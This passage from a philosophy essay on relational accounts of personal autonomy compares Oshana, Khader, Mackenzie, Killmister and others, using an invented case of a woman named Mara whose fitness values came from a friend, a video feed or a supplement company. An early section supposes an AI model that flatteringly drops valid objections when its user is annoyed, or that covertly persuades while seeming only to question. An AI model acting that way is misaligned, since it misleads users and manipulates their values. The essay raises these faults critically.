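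Christman made a good argument on the other side in the 2011 symposium, before such assistants existed. If the purpose of answering for our values is to make sure that we have thought them through, we could answer to a machine programmed cleverly enough to ask the right questions. He raised this as a problem for Westlund, since it would mean that her condition does not essentially depend on relations between people. Mara can now ask an assistant to argue against her way of life, and it can bring up injuries, lost evenings and the commercial interests of people who sell fitness. Westlund can't easily object that the critic isn't a real person, because she already allows imaginary critics.

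But for Westlund, answerability involves recognising what other people can legitimately ask of us, as well as testing our reasons. A friend whose birthday Mara missed for a training run can expect an explanation. It is doubtful that an assistant can, and if she closes the conversation halfway through, she has probably wronged nobody. The assistant can still help her answer to her friend by asking what she would say to them, as a diary or a novel might, even if she owes the assistant no answer.

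The claim that an assistant has no position of its own also seems exaggerated. Its developers train it to prefer some answers to others, and the writing suggestions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made Indian participants write more like Americans. An assistant can therefore do more than mirror Mara's perspective. It can offer a different one, even if nobody lives by it. But this brings back the problem of the shared feed, because if her friends consult the same assistant, their objections and her replies may have the same source.

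Whether the assistant helps Mara reflect depends largely on how it behaves when she disagrees with it. If it drops a valid objection as soon as she seems annoyed, she gets practice in winning arguments but not in facing criticism. If developers have trained it to persuade, it may change her values while appearing only to question them. Developers can test for and reduce both faults. A well-designed assistant could then be quite a good prompt for reflection, though it would not replace the friend with the birthday.

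### Mara's skills, confidence and answers

Meyers's account can give different verdicts on the three versions of Mara's story, because it depends on whether she used her skills as the value developed. In version A, her friend may have asked her on their runs what she was hoping to get out of it. In version B, she may have watched clips alone for months without asking herself anything. The reverse could also be true, if club members mocked anyone with doubts and a clip made her stop and think. Friedman's account, like Frankfurt's, gives the same verdict on all three versions, because Mara endorses the value in each.

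In version C, the company might have told Mara true things about her body while implying that she could never change it without the company's pills. By Allen's reasoning, this could have left her unable to evaluate herself fairly. But she now reasons well and is content with her life, so she presumably trusts herself enough to satisfy Govier and Benson. McLeod would also ask whether her trust is justified. If Mara is sure that she took up training entirely on her own initiative, in version C she overestimates how well she understands herself. She may also do so in version A, if she never noticed how much she wanted her friend's approval.

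Westlund's condition concerns only Mara's present readiness to answer, which is the same in every version. Suppose her sister complains that she never comes to dinner any more. If Mara listens, and can explain that she likes feeling strong and keeping promises to herself, she is answerable for the value. If she can only repeat that she used to find herself disgusting, she is more like the woman whose depression led her to exercise. We could not tell from either response whether the value began with a friend, a feed or a company. Someone who thinks the company's power over Mara reduces her autonomy, however well she answers her sister, has to look beyond Mara's abilities and attitudes.

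## Relational accounts that require particular social conditions

Marina Oshana holds that a person can reason well, trust herself and answer her critics, and still lack autonomy because somebody else controls her life. On her account, an autonomous person has the actual power to direct the most important affairs of her life, and directs them by principles she has set for herself. This power depends on her position among other people, so the account is constitutively relational.

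### Power over the main affairs of a life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Oshana's example of a feudal serf. He may be shrewd and content, but his lord controls the general and routine matters of his life, so Oshana concludes that he isn't autonomous. The serf would presumably still lack autonomy under a kind lord who rarely interfered, since he could follow his own plans only as long as the lord let him.

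Oshana requires competence at reasoning and adds several conditions on a person's situation. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, summarises some of them, and Oshana discusses another in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's book. They come to roughly this:

- She can pursue goals that differ from those of the people who have power over her.
- Nobody can force her to take responsibility for other people's needs and expectations.
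- She has a wide range of rights and options.
- She has enough money that others can't gain control over her through her needs.

With these conditions, Oshana can explain the Deferential Wife's lack of autonomy in a new way, by her actual subservience rather than her desire for it. Conversely, a newly released prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back, provided he can reason competently and nobody controls him any longer. Oshana therefore doesn't rule out any preference by its content. But two women who came to endorse being submissive housewives through the same process can differ in autonomy if only one of them lives in a society that would let her leave.

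Most adults depend on an employer, a bank or a doctor, so Oshana has to distinguish their situation from the serf's. She asks whether the insecurity affects an important area of the person's life, such as whom she marries or what work she does. She also asks how hard the person would have to struggle to challenge it, and what she would lose by doing so. By this test, a tenured professor is usually autonomous, even though a university pays her salary. A hotel maid who is one pay cheque away from homelessness often isn't, because she could lose her home if she refuses her manager's demands.

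Oshana requires that an autonomous person live by principles she has set for herself. A former serf who now has money, rights and no master might still live by values that a skilled manipulator gave him. His power over his own affairs can't show whether he set those values for himself, so Oshana would also need an account of authenticity.

### Enough options to choose from

Joseph Raz imagines a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. She may have excellent judgment, but she has to use all of it to stay alive, and Raz denies that she can be autonomous. Susan Brison similarly claims that if a society doesn't offer someone a wide enough range of significant options, her choices are less autonomous, however good her reasoning is.

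Either a drought or a husband can leave someone with too few options. Raz's hounded woman lacks options although no other person has power over her, so her problem differs from the one Oshana describes, which is being under other people's power.

It is hard to say how many options autonomy requires. Counting them isn't enough, because forty brands of shampoo add very little to anyone's autonomy. Natalie Stoljar suggests that autonomous people must be free to do otherwise than an oppressive norm requires, without losing anything. Khader points out that this freedom, taken literally, requires only two options. Stoljar clearly wants more than that, but to say how much more, she needs a view about which norms are oppressive. A lawyer who wears shorts to court will also lose clients, but few people would conclude that the dress code has deprived him of autonomy.

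### Recognising correct norms

Other philosophers tie autonomy to moral facts outside the person. Susan Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, a sadistic tyrant's son who was raised to share his father's values. JoJo wholeheartedly approves of his own cruelty, so he passes Frankfurt's test. Wolf argues he is neither free nor responsible, because his upbringing damaged his ability to tell right from wrong. On her view, a free person must be able to recognise what morality requires, but may still ignore it.

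Wolf's argument is mainly about responsibility, and JoJo may be a better example of reduced responsibility than of reduced autonomy. We might blame him less than we would another torturer and still think his cruelty is his own.

Stoljar applies a similar idea to women who have absorbed false beliefs about femininity, such as a woman who risks pregnancy to prove she is fertile and fit to marry. Stoljar thinks a preference can't be autonomous if oppressive norms of femininity have influenced it, because a woman who has thoroughly absorbed such norms can't criticise them competently. Her view explains the common reaction to Benson's student better than Christman's test did, since it implies that the student can't properly criticise the norm that ties her worth to her looks.

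In another chapter of Veltman and Piper's book, Diana Meyers notes that Stoljar sometimes makes the weaker claim that these norms undermine autonomy only if they influence a woman too much. "Too much" might refer to how often she conforms, how badly the norm harms her, or how much she is motivated by a wish to conform. A woman might wear make-up every day because she enjoys it, and once agree to a dangerous operation purely to fit in. It isn't clear which of these choices Stoljar should consider less autonomous.

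In his early work, Benson tried to avoid relying on objective moral truths by using the standards of the people and institutions in a person's own life. But the student in his example knows the standards of the people around her extremely well, so we need a standard from somewhere else to say that she fails to recognise the right norms.

On strongly substantive accounts, the content of the Deferential Wife's preference is enough to make it non-autonomous. Hill appeals to her lack of self-respect, and Babbitt to her objective interests. Babbitt doubts that full information and a vivid imagination would change the wife's mind, and thinks she would first have to undergo a kind of conversion.

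Babbitt allows that a person can gain autonomy through a conversion they didn't autonomously choose. This is awkward for anyone who wants autonomy to exclude manipulation. If a friend tricked the wife into attending a course that left her proud and independent, Babbitt's account would seem to count her as more autonomous, whatever methods the course used. Babbitt agrees that some conversions destroy autonomy, as when someone becomes the mindless follower of a cult leader. But Meyers objects that Babbitt gives people no way to tell which kind of converter they have met.

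### The fox and Vasanti

Much of this debate concerns adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's example is a fox who stops wanting some grapes because he can't reach them. Elster distinguishes this from learning. A fox who tastes a grape and finds it sour has a reason to stop wanting the grapes, whereas Elster's fox changes his mind without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't have.

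Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women have to put up with once they have left their own families to live with a husband. Nussbaum attributes such preferences to lifelong habituation. A test that compares people's values with their earlier ones could detect that the fox gave up a desire, but it might find no change in Vasanti, who may never have hoped for anything better.

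These theorists would judge Vasanti's autonomy differently. For Oshana and Brison, it matters whether she could leave. If she would lose her home and income by leaving, she lacks autonomy, and she would lack it even if she had never accepted the abuse. For Stoljar, the problem is more likely to be her belief about women's lot, so a rich woman who held the same belief and could leave might lack autonomy too. Friedman would ask whether Vasanti stayed for something she really cared about.

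Adapting to poor options isn't always a failing. A man who loses the use of his legs may come to love chess more than he loved football, and that love would be real. In her earlier work, Khader therefore distinguished adaptive preferences from a lack of autonomy. As Meyers explains, Khader starts from basic human needs that people in many cultures recognise. If a group of women have these needs unmet, we have grounds to suspect that their preferences are adaptive, but we have to talk to them to find out. One woman may eat last because she thinks she deserves less, and another because she is saving food for a sick child.

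### The objection that only approved lives count

Christman argued in 2004 that Oshana is implicitly committed to an egalitarian ideal. On his reading, her conditions make autonomy incompatible with any non-egalitarian political arrangement, so a woman who freely enters a convent wouldn't count as autonomous there.

Oshana can reply that she takes no position on what people should want. A nun who could leave her convent, recover her savings and disagree with the abbess without punishment has a good deal of power over her life, even if she never uses it. This reply covers some hierarchies, but not those that people join in order to bind themselves. A monk may value his vow because he can't take it back at will. Oshana would have to say that he has given up some autonomy for something he values more. That description is reasonable, though he might say that he governs himself by keeping his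 vow.

### Khader on bad advice and paternalism

Khader asks what would happen if people used these definitions in an unjust world. She thinks feminists need a concept of autonomy both as an ideal of character and as a limit on paternalism, and that accounts requiring good social conditions serve neither purpose.

Her main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, watches her weight and takes care to seem agreeable, because clients and colleagues might otherwise think her hostile or less competent. Complying with these expectations helps her career, but it does nothing to weaken them and may strengthen them. If autonomy consists in having whatever opportunities bring success in Lydia's society, and an autonomous person uses them, then Lydia should comply. If autonomy instead requires equality, she should act as though she were already an equal, and she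 will probably lose cases and promotions as a result. Another woman who acted as though it were safe to report sexual harassment could lose her job.

This seems unfair to the accounts as definitions. Clean water might be part of the definition of a healthy life, but that wouldn't mean people with polluted wells should drink as though their water were clean. Khader anticipates something like this reply. She argues that an account only of what people's circumstances should be like no longer describes a trait of character, and that we already have the word "opportunity" for what it does describe. She is right that such an account would give Lydia no guidance, but Lydia's employer could still use it to work out what to change.

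Khader's argument about paternalism is harder to answer. If oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, respect for autonomy protects them from paternalism less than it protects the people who oppress them. Such a definition could even support coercion, because banning a practice sometimes gives people more options. Clare Chambers, for example, has argued for banning breast implants, partly because a ban may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

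Oshana replies that oppressive conditions, rather than a concept of autonomy, diminish people's autonomy. But people use concepts to justify what they do. According to Narayan, supporters of coercive policies against veiling often say that women with few options make choices that deserve less respect. Oshana also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a person's autonomy.

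Other defenders say that there are reasons other than autonomy to protect people from coercion. Stoljar appeals to the principle that the state may interfere only to prevent harm, and Catriona Mackenzie appeals to people's rationality. Khader answers that liberals since Mill have usually valued such protections because coercion stops people from living autonomous lives.

Oshana's defenders have a point. A reformer who forced a serf to change his religion for his own good would wrong the serf, and it would be strange to think the wrong smaller because the lord already controls much of the serf's life. So the serf must have some claim against coercion that doesn't depend on his social position. But this claim seems to rest on his ability to judge and decide for himself, which is autonomy as defined in the psychological accounts. The defenders can therefore avoid the objection, but probably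 only by keeping a second concept of autonomy alongside Oshana's.

Khader also worries that these accounts make it easy to overlook what people lose through reform. Lydia may have come to enjoy her beauty routine. If a ban took it away and gave her new opportunities, this could count as a gain under an account that treats opportunities as part of autonomy, regardless of how she felt about it. Khader thinks reformers should notice such losses, though the losses need not always stop a reform.

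Some critics add that it is disrespectful to tell a woman that she isn't autonomous when she endorses her own way of life. Whether it is depends on the speaker's reason, since someone who tells Vasanti that she had no real choice may be criticising her circumstances rather than her judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khader and McGill suggested in 2022 that the two sides often talk past each other. Supporters of substantive accounts often want a concept that best expresses the need for liberation, while their opponents want one that also fits the views of the people whose autonomy is in dispute.

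### People who resist

Requiring particular social conditions can also seem to deny autonomy to people who show a great deal of it. Meyers mentions "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters", who thrive on opposing their society's norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of runaway slaves, who persisted while the people around them violently denied that they could decide anything for themselves. These slaves seem to have acted on their own values as clearly as anyone could.

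Oshana could reply that the slave ran away to get the power over her life that she lacked. Oshana's third question is relevant here because a person who has to spend her whole life resisting, like Raz's woman on the island, has little energy left for anything else she might have wanted. This seems right about the slave's life as a whole, but it doesn't make the values for which she ran any less her own. Owning one's values appears to be different from having power over one's life, and a person can have either without the other.

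### Veiling, genital cutting and other ideas of the person

Pirzadi women probably have little autonomy by Oshana's standards, because seclusion makes them dependent on male relatives. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", because they know the benefits and drawbacks of seclusion well. Khader, drawing on Narayan, describes women who veil partly because they need the income from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine would weaken the norm of veiling but leave the women poorer.

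Oshana could accept all this and reply that a prisoner who bargains well with his guards is still a prisoner. But the comparison holds only if the women regard their seclusion as a prison, and the value they place on modesty suggests that some may not.

Meyers is equally cautious about female genital cutting, which does far more physical harm, and thinks we lack the consensus to conclude that no one can comply with it autonomously. One can agree with her and still oppose the practice because it causes injuries and because many who undergo it are girls too young to choose.

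Some traditions question the liberal idea of the person more thoroughly. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames interpret Confucius as holding that people are constituted by their roles. On this interpretation, there is no separate self that decides whether to be a daughter, a sister or a teacher. Oshana's condition about other people's needs then looks odd, since a daughter who could ignore her ageing parents without reproach would have lost part of who she is. Confucian roles do allow dissent. The *Analects* tells children to object gently when their parents go wrong, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* denies that simply obeying a father's orders is filial.

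Ubuntu is a southern African ideal often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons." The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who is often cited in discussions of ubuntu, argued that the community makes a human being into a person. On his account, people achieve personhood gradually, by taking on obligations to others, and they can fail to achieve it. Long training in the community's norms would then help produce a self rather than interfere with a finished one. Noggle said something similar about early childhood, but Menkiti's account extends the idea much further into life. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti gives the community too large a role, since people can also step back and judge its practices. African philosophers therefore disagree with one another, and not only with Western philosophers, about how far a person can stand apart from her community.

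### Whether any list of conditions is free of culture

Meyers distinguishes theories of autonomy that use values to prescribe what people should choose, as Babbitt's does, from theories that use values only to describe how autonomous people choose. She suspects that no theory can avoid using values in the second way, since even rational choice theory assumes that consistency is valuable. She compares her own account with the experimental method in science, which is based on valuing accurate data but doesn't determine what scientists will discover.

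The distinction is useful, but an account that leaves people's choices open may still favour a particular culture. Meyers's list of the skills that make people autonomous includes resisting pressure to follow convention. A Confucian might think that learning a convention well takes at least as much skill, and might wonder why the list includes only resistance.

Hardly anyone would object to Oshana's condition that people have enough to live on, but her condition that they be free to refuse responsibility for other people's needs is much more contested. Khader's list of basic needs is more likely to be independent of culture, because she limits it to what people from many cultures can accept. But such a list will be too short for many disputed cases, such as that of a serf who is healthy, well fed and safe from violence but still has a master.

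The more contested conditions may still be correct, since a value can be correct even if its origin is local. Many societies once accepted slavery, for example, and the demand to abolish it came from particular people with particular traditions. But anyone who includes such a value in the definition of autonomy has to defend it on other grounds, because arguing that autonomy requires it would be circular.

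### Minimal definitions

Narayan and Sarah Buss try to avoid these disputes by requiring much less for autonomy. Narayan requires only that a person be a normal, unimpaired adult whom nobody coerces. Buss distinguishes healthy people from those with an affliction such as intense pain, fear or depression, which she thinks impairs autonomy only if it severely distorts their reasoning. On either definition, Lydia and the Pirzadi women are probably autonomous, so nobody can overrule them on the ground that they lack autonomy.

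Even these definitions depend on some norms, because someone has to decide who is normal and what counts as an affliction. In Benson's story, the experts who shared the physician's view of his wife might have judged that she failed Buss's test. Doctors can correct such mistakes with evidence, though, and people disagree less about health than about how women should live.

The larger problem is that these definitions leave out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they overlook the effects of gender norms on people who are neither ill nor under direct coercion. They also miss most manipulation. A minimal definition suits Narayan's purpose, which is to limit what the state may force on people, but it is much less useful for deciding which values are a person's own.

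### Mara and the power of a platform

Mara doesn't resemble the serf in any of the three versions of her story. She can delete the app or ignore the advertisements, and her friend can't make her run. Oshana would therefore probably consider her autonomous in all three, as long as she set her principles for herself.

But suppose Mara later becomes a personal trainer who finds nearly all her clients through the video feed. One week the engineers change how the feed ranks clips, and she loses half her bookings. She can't find out why, the company doesn't answer her messages, and she would lose her audience if she moved to another platform. She notices that leaner trainers seem to do better, so she eats less. Nobody has deceived her or exploited a weakness in her reasoning, and the engineers may have been trying to show viewers what they like.

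The company's power threatens Mara's autonomy when judged by Oshana's three questions. Her livelihood is at risk, she has no effective way to challenge the decision, and leaving the platform would cost her most of her income. Oshana can reach this conclusion without finding any manipulation, which is an advantage over the definitions that depend on the influencer's intentions. The conclusion would hold even if the company published every detail of its ranking and Mara understood it perfectly.

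Brison would ask whether Mara has other good ways to make a living. Stoljar's account concerns the value itself, so it could apply before Mara earns anything from the feed. On this account, her preference for a lean body wouldn't be autonomous if it came from an oppressive norm of femininity, and this could be true even in version A if her friends at the running club had absorbed the same norm. But Mara might value being lean and disciplined because it makes her feel strong. To show that her preference isn't autonomous, Stoljar would need to show both that it came from such a norm and that the norm is oppressive.

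Oshana's verdict on the company also needs a further standard. Her test is whether the area of life is important and whether the burden of keeping control over it is excessive, but we can't settle what counts as excessive just by describing who depends on whom. A novelist may depend on a few reviewers who never explain themselves, and one season of bad reviews can end her career. The friend who runs the club could exclude Mara, who would then lose most of her social life. We might think the company owes Mara advance notice, an explanation and a person to complain to, while the reviewers owe the novelist only an honest opinion. This is a view about fair treatment, and people who disagree about what businesses owe to those who rely on them will disagree about whether Mara is autonomous.

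## Hybrid accounts that combine several conditions

If owning one's values and having power over one's life are different things, a definition of autonomy can require both. Hybrid accounts do this by combining conditions on a person's mind with conditions on her social situation. Philosophers who propose them must also say what follows when a person meets only some of the conditions.

### Three dimensions and the facts they need

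In the best-known hybrid account, Catriona Mackenzie groups seven conditions under three dimensions. Penczek (2024) sets out the conditions in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*.

| Dimension | Conditions | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom; opportunities | Which personal and political liberties she has, whether others coerce, exploit or manipulate her, and whether she can get schooling, work, health care and other things that matter to her |
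| Self-governance | Competence; an authentic practical identity | How well she reasons, controls herself, reads emotions and imagines other ways to live, and whether she would accept her identity as her own after reflecting on it and its history |
| Self-authorization | Accountability; attitudes to herself; recognition by others | Whether she will give reasons and reconsider them, whether she respects, trusts and values herself, and whether other people treat her as someone who can run her own life |

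A person's practical identity is the view of herself that makes her life seem worth living and her actions worth doing. It includes her values, goals and commitments.

Mackenzie uses the example of Martin Luther King. Other people severely restricted his freedom and opportunities, but he governed himself to a high degree and had a strong sense of his own authority. Mackenzie can describe both facts, whereas Oshana would have to stress the first and Frankfurt the second.

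In *Relational autonomy*, she offers the three dimensions as a possible way to resolve the disputes between procedural and substantive accounts, and between accounts limited to a person's mind and those that include conditions outside it. She doesn't think that the dimensions follow from one deeper idea, or that they are separate concepts sharing a name. She adds that they affect one another. For example, a patient whose doctors never believe her may stop trusting her own judgement, and then stop using skills she still has.

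Penczek objects that a person can have these skills without using them. A careful investor in a hurry might buy shares in a company she despises. Penczek would therefore also require that a particular decision fit the person's practical identity. This seems right for single decisions, but it is less useful for Mara, because her training fits her identity very well and the question is how she came to have that identity.

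Penczek also thinks Mackenzie can easily handle the case of a man who identifies with values that others instilled in him through years of lies. The liars violated his freedom and his standing as someone who makes his own decisions, so he isn't fully autonomous, however much he approves of the result. But Mackenzie reaches this conclusion by including freedom from manipulation among the liberties that self-determination requires, so we still need a separate definition of manipulation to tell whether the supplement company manipulated Mara.

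### Four dimensions inside the person

Killmister (2018), in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, also divides autonomy into dimensions, but she derives all of them from the idea of self-governance. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, in a review with the same title as the book, explains that her account depends on commitments. A person's values, beliefs, goals and intentions commit her to further things, as valuing honesty commits a man to filling in his tax return truthfully. The four dimensions are:

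- Self-definition, or how well her values, beliefs and goals fit together.
- Self-realisation, or whether her intentions follow from her deliberation and her actions from her intentions.
- Self-unification, or whether what she intends and does fits what she values and believes. She can repair a conflict by changing either.
- Self-constitution, or how far she takes on commitments at all.

Killmister uses the first three to measure local autonomy and the last to measure global autonomy. Self-constitution also sets a minimum for being autonomous. A person must have some values, beliefs or goals, be willing and able to deliberate and act, and be able to bring the two together.

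Killmister's account helps with the case of the Deferential Wife, who is highly autonomous locally because her commitments fit together so well. Her global autonomy is low, presumably because she commits herself to so little apart from her husband's wishes. Killmister points out that this puts her in a double bind. If she formed interests of her own, she would become more autonomous globally but less autonomous locally, because the new interests would conflict with her deference, which explains why leaving such a life can feel like losing control of it.

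As Mitchell-Yellin describes them, none of these dimensions requires anything of the person's society. Oppression can cause her to commit herself to a narrower range of things, but the absence of oppression is not part of the definition of autonomy. Killmister's account is therefore closer to an individualist account with several measures than to Mackenzie's hybrid.

Killmister's account also shares the difficulty that individualist accounts have with manipulation. She admits that she can't show that a thoroughly manipulated person lacks autonomy, and she thinks her rivals can't either. She rejects any requirement about how a person acquired her values, because it "casts its net too wide" and excludes much of the early education that makes children capable of autonomy.

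Mitchell-Yellin suggests using history differently, to decide whether something is a value at all. Valuing a thing partly means being glad when it does well and sorry when it does badly, and a person can only show this over time. A hypnotist could therefore implant an urge overnight, but not a value, while a child's tendencies would become values as she lived with them. This is plausible, but it only delays the problem, because after eighteen months of enjoying good runs and regretting missed ones, Mara does value her fitness, regardless of who prompted her to start.

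### Hybrids for judging algorithmic systems

Rubel and colleagues wanted a definition of autonomy for judging automated decisions and saw no need to choose between Christman's account and Oshana's. They require procedural independence, which includes self-awareness, rationality and some authenticity. They also require substantive independence, which closely follows Oshana's conditions on a person's power, money and options.

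They treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy, without claiming that it is necessary or sufficient for it. If a man would reject his values after reflecting on them, we have reason to suspect that something in his circumstances has compromised his autonomy, though further facts could remove the suspicion.

In one of their examples, an employer keeps promoting an employee's similarly qualified colleagues instead of her because he values her work and wants to keep relying on her. She comes to think that she wouldn't have liked management anyway because of the longer hours and unfamiliar people. She reasons well and her employer treats her kindly, but Rubel and colleagues think her preference conflicts with her autonomy because she formed it in response to limited opportunities.

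Small interferences can also add up to a loss of substantive independence. Between 2004 and 2012, New York police stopped people in the street over 4.4 million times. Black people made up 52 percent of those stopped but only 23 percent of the city's population, and 98.5 percent of the searches for weapons found none. One stop usually took little of a person's time. But Rubel and colleagues argue that constant exposure to arbitrary stops reduced residents' autonomy, a loss we would miss if we judged each stop separately.

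They don't choose between Christman and Oshana because the two usually agree about who has been wronged. The two do disagree about a successful professional who controls her own life but longs to defer to a husband. Oshana considers her autonomous, while Christman doesn't, because she is alienated from the life she leads. But neither needs to think that anyone has wronged her. This is a good reason to set the dispute aside when the wrong is clear. It doesn't help with Mara, because people who disagree about version C disagree about whether the company wronged her.

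Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, prefer as inclusive an account of autonomy as possible. Their model has five parts: a person's capacities for self-determination, the duties these create for others, respect from other people, self-respect, and using the capacities. They add material, economic, legal, cultural and informational resources as preconditions and compare them to oxygen, which people need to be autonomous but which isn't part of autonomy.

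They count undeveloped capacities as well as developed ones. Otherwise, a girl whose family prevented her from ever becoming autonomous would have no claim to respect for her autonomy. They also include the use of these capacities, because a woman might have every ability and opportunity but still follow an authority blindly or act on whims.

Laitinen and Sahlgren treat culture as a resource, so they can allow that autonomy depends on culture without defining it by culture. Nobody can choose between becoming an opera singer and becoming a footballer in a society that has neither, and people who have never encountered the idea of autonomy can't aim at it. But Laitinen and Sahlgren concede that judgements about autonomy involve values. In an example they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, restricting someone's religion is a serious matter, while a red light hardly affects her autonomy,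 even though it stops her. The difference depends on what is important in human life, and they accept that people disagree about this.

Their account also applies to systems that have no intentions. A clock has no duties, but it ought to be such that people can tell the time from it, and a feed likewise ought to be such that it doesn't manipulate people. But they rely largely on Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intention, so it is unclear whether the feed in version B fails this standard. They also describe autonomy in the fullest sense as choosing for reasons one can understand and endorse, without a history of manipulation. Like Mackenzie's, their definition of autonomy includes manipulation and so depends on an account of what manipulation is.

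### All required, weighed or chosen by purpose

The strictest way to combine conditions is to require all of them. Laitinen and Sahlgren do this for full autonomy, which seems reasonable for an ideal. Requiring all of them for basic autonomy would exclude King and probably most people who have ever lived.

Another way to combine the conditions is to score each one and weigh the scores. Suppose Ines lives in a free country and is very self-confident but rarely thinks about her values, while Petra meets every condition moderately well. The numbers below are invented, and no existing scale could produce them.

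| | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorization | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Petra | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Ines is more autonomous if we average the scores, but Petra is more autonomous if we compare their lowest scores. The average also depends on how we weight the dimensions. Ines stays ahead until self-governance counts two and a half times as much as each of the others. If it counts three times as much, her average falls to 0.58 and Petra is ahead. If we require at least 0.5 on every dimension, only Petra qualifies, and if we require 0.7, neither does.

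The choice between the average and the lowest score depends on whether rights and confidence can make up for a lack of reflection, a value judgement that no further fact about the two women would settle. Taking the average assumes that they can, and also that a tenth of a point of freedom is worth a tenth of a point of self-respect. A researcher who published only the totals would be presenting these value judgements as measurements.

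Averaging can also give a high score to someone with no commitments. Mitchell-Yellin adapts one of Killmister's cases to describe a person who gives up every value, goal and intention and goes with the flow. She has no conflicting commitments, so Killmister seems to have to rate her highly on all three local dimensions. Three perfect scores and a zero for self-constitution would average 0.75, which is higher than Ines's score. Killmister avoids this result by setting a minimum for self-constitution. Mitchell-Yellin thinks it would be simpler to say that commitments can't fit together if there aren't any.

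On Mackenzie's account, the conditions for autonomy are neither individually necessary nor jointly sufficient. Anyone assessing a person's autonomy first has to specify the purpose of the assessment and whether it covers one decision, one area of life or the person's whole life. These choices determine which conditions matter most and how much of each is enough. A surgeon who needs Ines's consent should find out how well she can reason about the operation. A judge deciding whether to blame her for a theft would ask whether she could recognise the reasons against it and control herself. A minister planning schools would look mostly at what opportunities people like her have.

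This is the most sensible of the three rules, because we want to know different things on these occasions. It also answers much of Khader's worry about paternalism. Mackenzie holds that a lack of freedom, opportunity or recognition should never be the only ground for denying that someone is autonomous, so nobody could overrule a woman's choices just because she is poor. But this protection doesn't follow from the three dimensions. Mackenzie adds it because she worries that people might misuse them.

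The purpose of an assessment can also suit the assessor's interests. An insurer might judge a depressed man competent to sign away a claim and, a week later, incompetent to manage a payout. Both judgments could be correct, since the tasks differ, but the insurer has an interest in both. Someone without that interest would have to set the thresholds for competence, preferably before the case arose.

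### The same dimensions with local thresholds

One might hope to fix the dimensions for everyone and let each society decide how much of each is enough. Countries already treat adulthood roughly this way. Nearly all distinguish adults from children, but they set different ages for voting, marrying and buying alcohol.

Mackenzie doesn't propose exactly this, but Penczek uses a similar flexibility to defend her against Christman's objection that accounts requiring social conditions favour liberal societies. Penczek replies that Mackenzie can interpret the required freedoms to suit the context, give them less weight and set a low minimum.

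A low enough threshold makes a dimension meaningless. Suppose the leaders of a strict community accept freedom as a dimension of autonomy, but set the threshold so low that a wife meets it if she may choose what to cook. They have then accepted the universal list without changing anything.

To prevent this, we would need a universal minimum below which no society may set its thresholds. We might base it on values that reasonable people share, which the philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen proposes as a basis for a weakly substantive account. For instance, people of very different faiths might agree that nobody should come to see her life as worthless. With a minimum based on this, we could recognize what Benson's physician did to his wife, even in a society where wives normally defer to their husbands.

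What such a minimum rules out depends on who counts as reasonable. If only people who believe in the equality of the sexes are reasonable, the minimum will be demanding, and many communities will reject it and deny that they are unreasonable. If everyone who argues in good faith is reasonable, most will accept it, but the Deferential Wife will easily meet it because she is proud of her life. The second reading seems better for a universal definition, though it leaves the most disputed cases to local thresholds.

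The same dimensions probably do not suit everyone, either. Marway (2023), in *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?*, regards accounts like Mackenzie's and Killmister's as significant advances. But she notes that transnational feminists, who consider the effects of colonialism and the global economy, may worry about how general these accounts are when applied to women in the global south. She proposes amendments and applies them to commercial surrogacy.

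Surrogacy shows why general headings may not be enough. A woman might carry a child for a foreign couple and use the fee to move out of her mother-in-law's house. The contract restricts what she eats and where she sleeps for nine months, but afterwards she is freer than she has ever been. An assessor could record all of this under self-determination and still not know whether the arrangement made her more autonomous. That depends on how she compares nine months of obeying a clinic with twenty years of obeying her mother-in-law, and a local threshold might reflect her neighbours' comparison instead of hers.

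### Thresholds set by people whom technology has shaped

Even a well-chosen threshold can move as people's expectations change. Suppose a parliament asks its citizens how far a company may go in influencing how people see themselves. At first, most citizens object to advertisements timed to people's moods. Twenty years later, most citizens have grown up with such advertisements and find them as ordinary as billboards, so parliament relaxes the rule. The advertising in version C now meets the local standard, although the company is doing what it did before.

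We can't assume that the earlier citizens were right. People used to worry that novels would corrupt young women, and they stopped worrying because experience showed the fear was foolish. Citizens may likewise have learned that mood-based advertising is mostly harmless. But they may only have become used to it, and the two can feel much the same to them. Keeping the original threshold forever could preserve a mistake, just as judging a person only by her initial values could.

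Comparing heavy and light users of a technology would help a little. If heavy users of feeds accept mood-based advertising and similar people who rarely use feeds don't, the feeds may have produced the acceptance. This wouldn't show that the acceptance is mistaken, since heavy users may also know more about what the advertisements do. We could also ask whether citizens would keep the threshold after learning how they came to favour it. This applies Christman's historical test to a whole society and has the same weakness, because citizens would judge the history by standards they acquired through it.

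This problem also applies to Freyenhagen's shared values. If reasonable people all use the same few systems, their agreement, like that of Mara's friends, is weaker evidence that a value is independent of technology. It is still some evidence. Most people learned arithmetic from similar textbooks, and we don't doubt arithmetic for that reason. But we can check arithmetic without the textbooks, and a threshold for self-respect is much harder to check without consulting anyone's values.

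### Mara's profiles and the charge of relabelling

Mara's profiles in the three versions differ less than one might expect. The table is based on the assumption that she lives in a free country, has decent options and doesn't yet earn her living from the feed.

| Account | A: friend and club | B: video feed | C: supplement company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackenzie | High on all three dimensions | The same, unless the feed manipulated her | Lower self-determination if the company manipulated her; lower self-governance if she would reject the value on learning its history |
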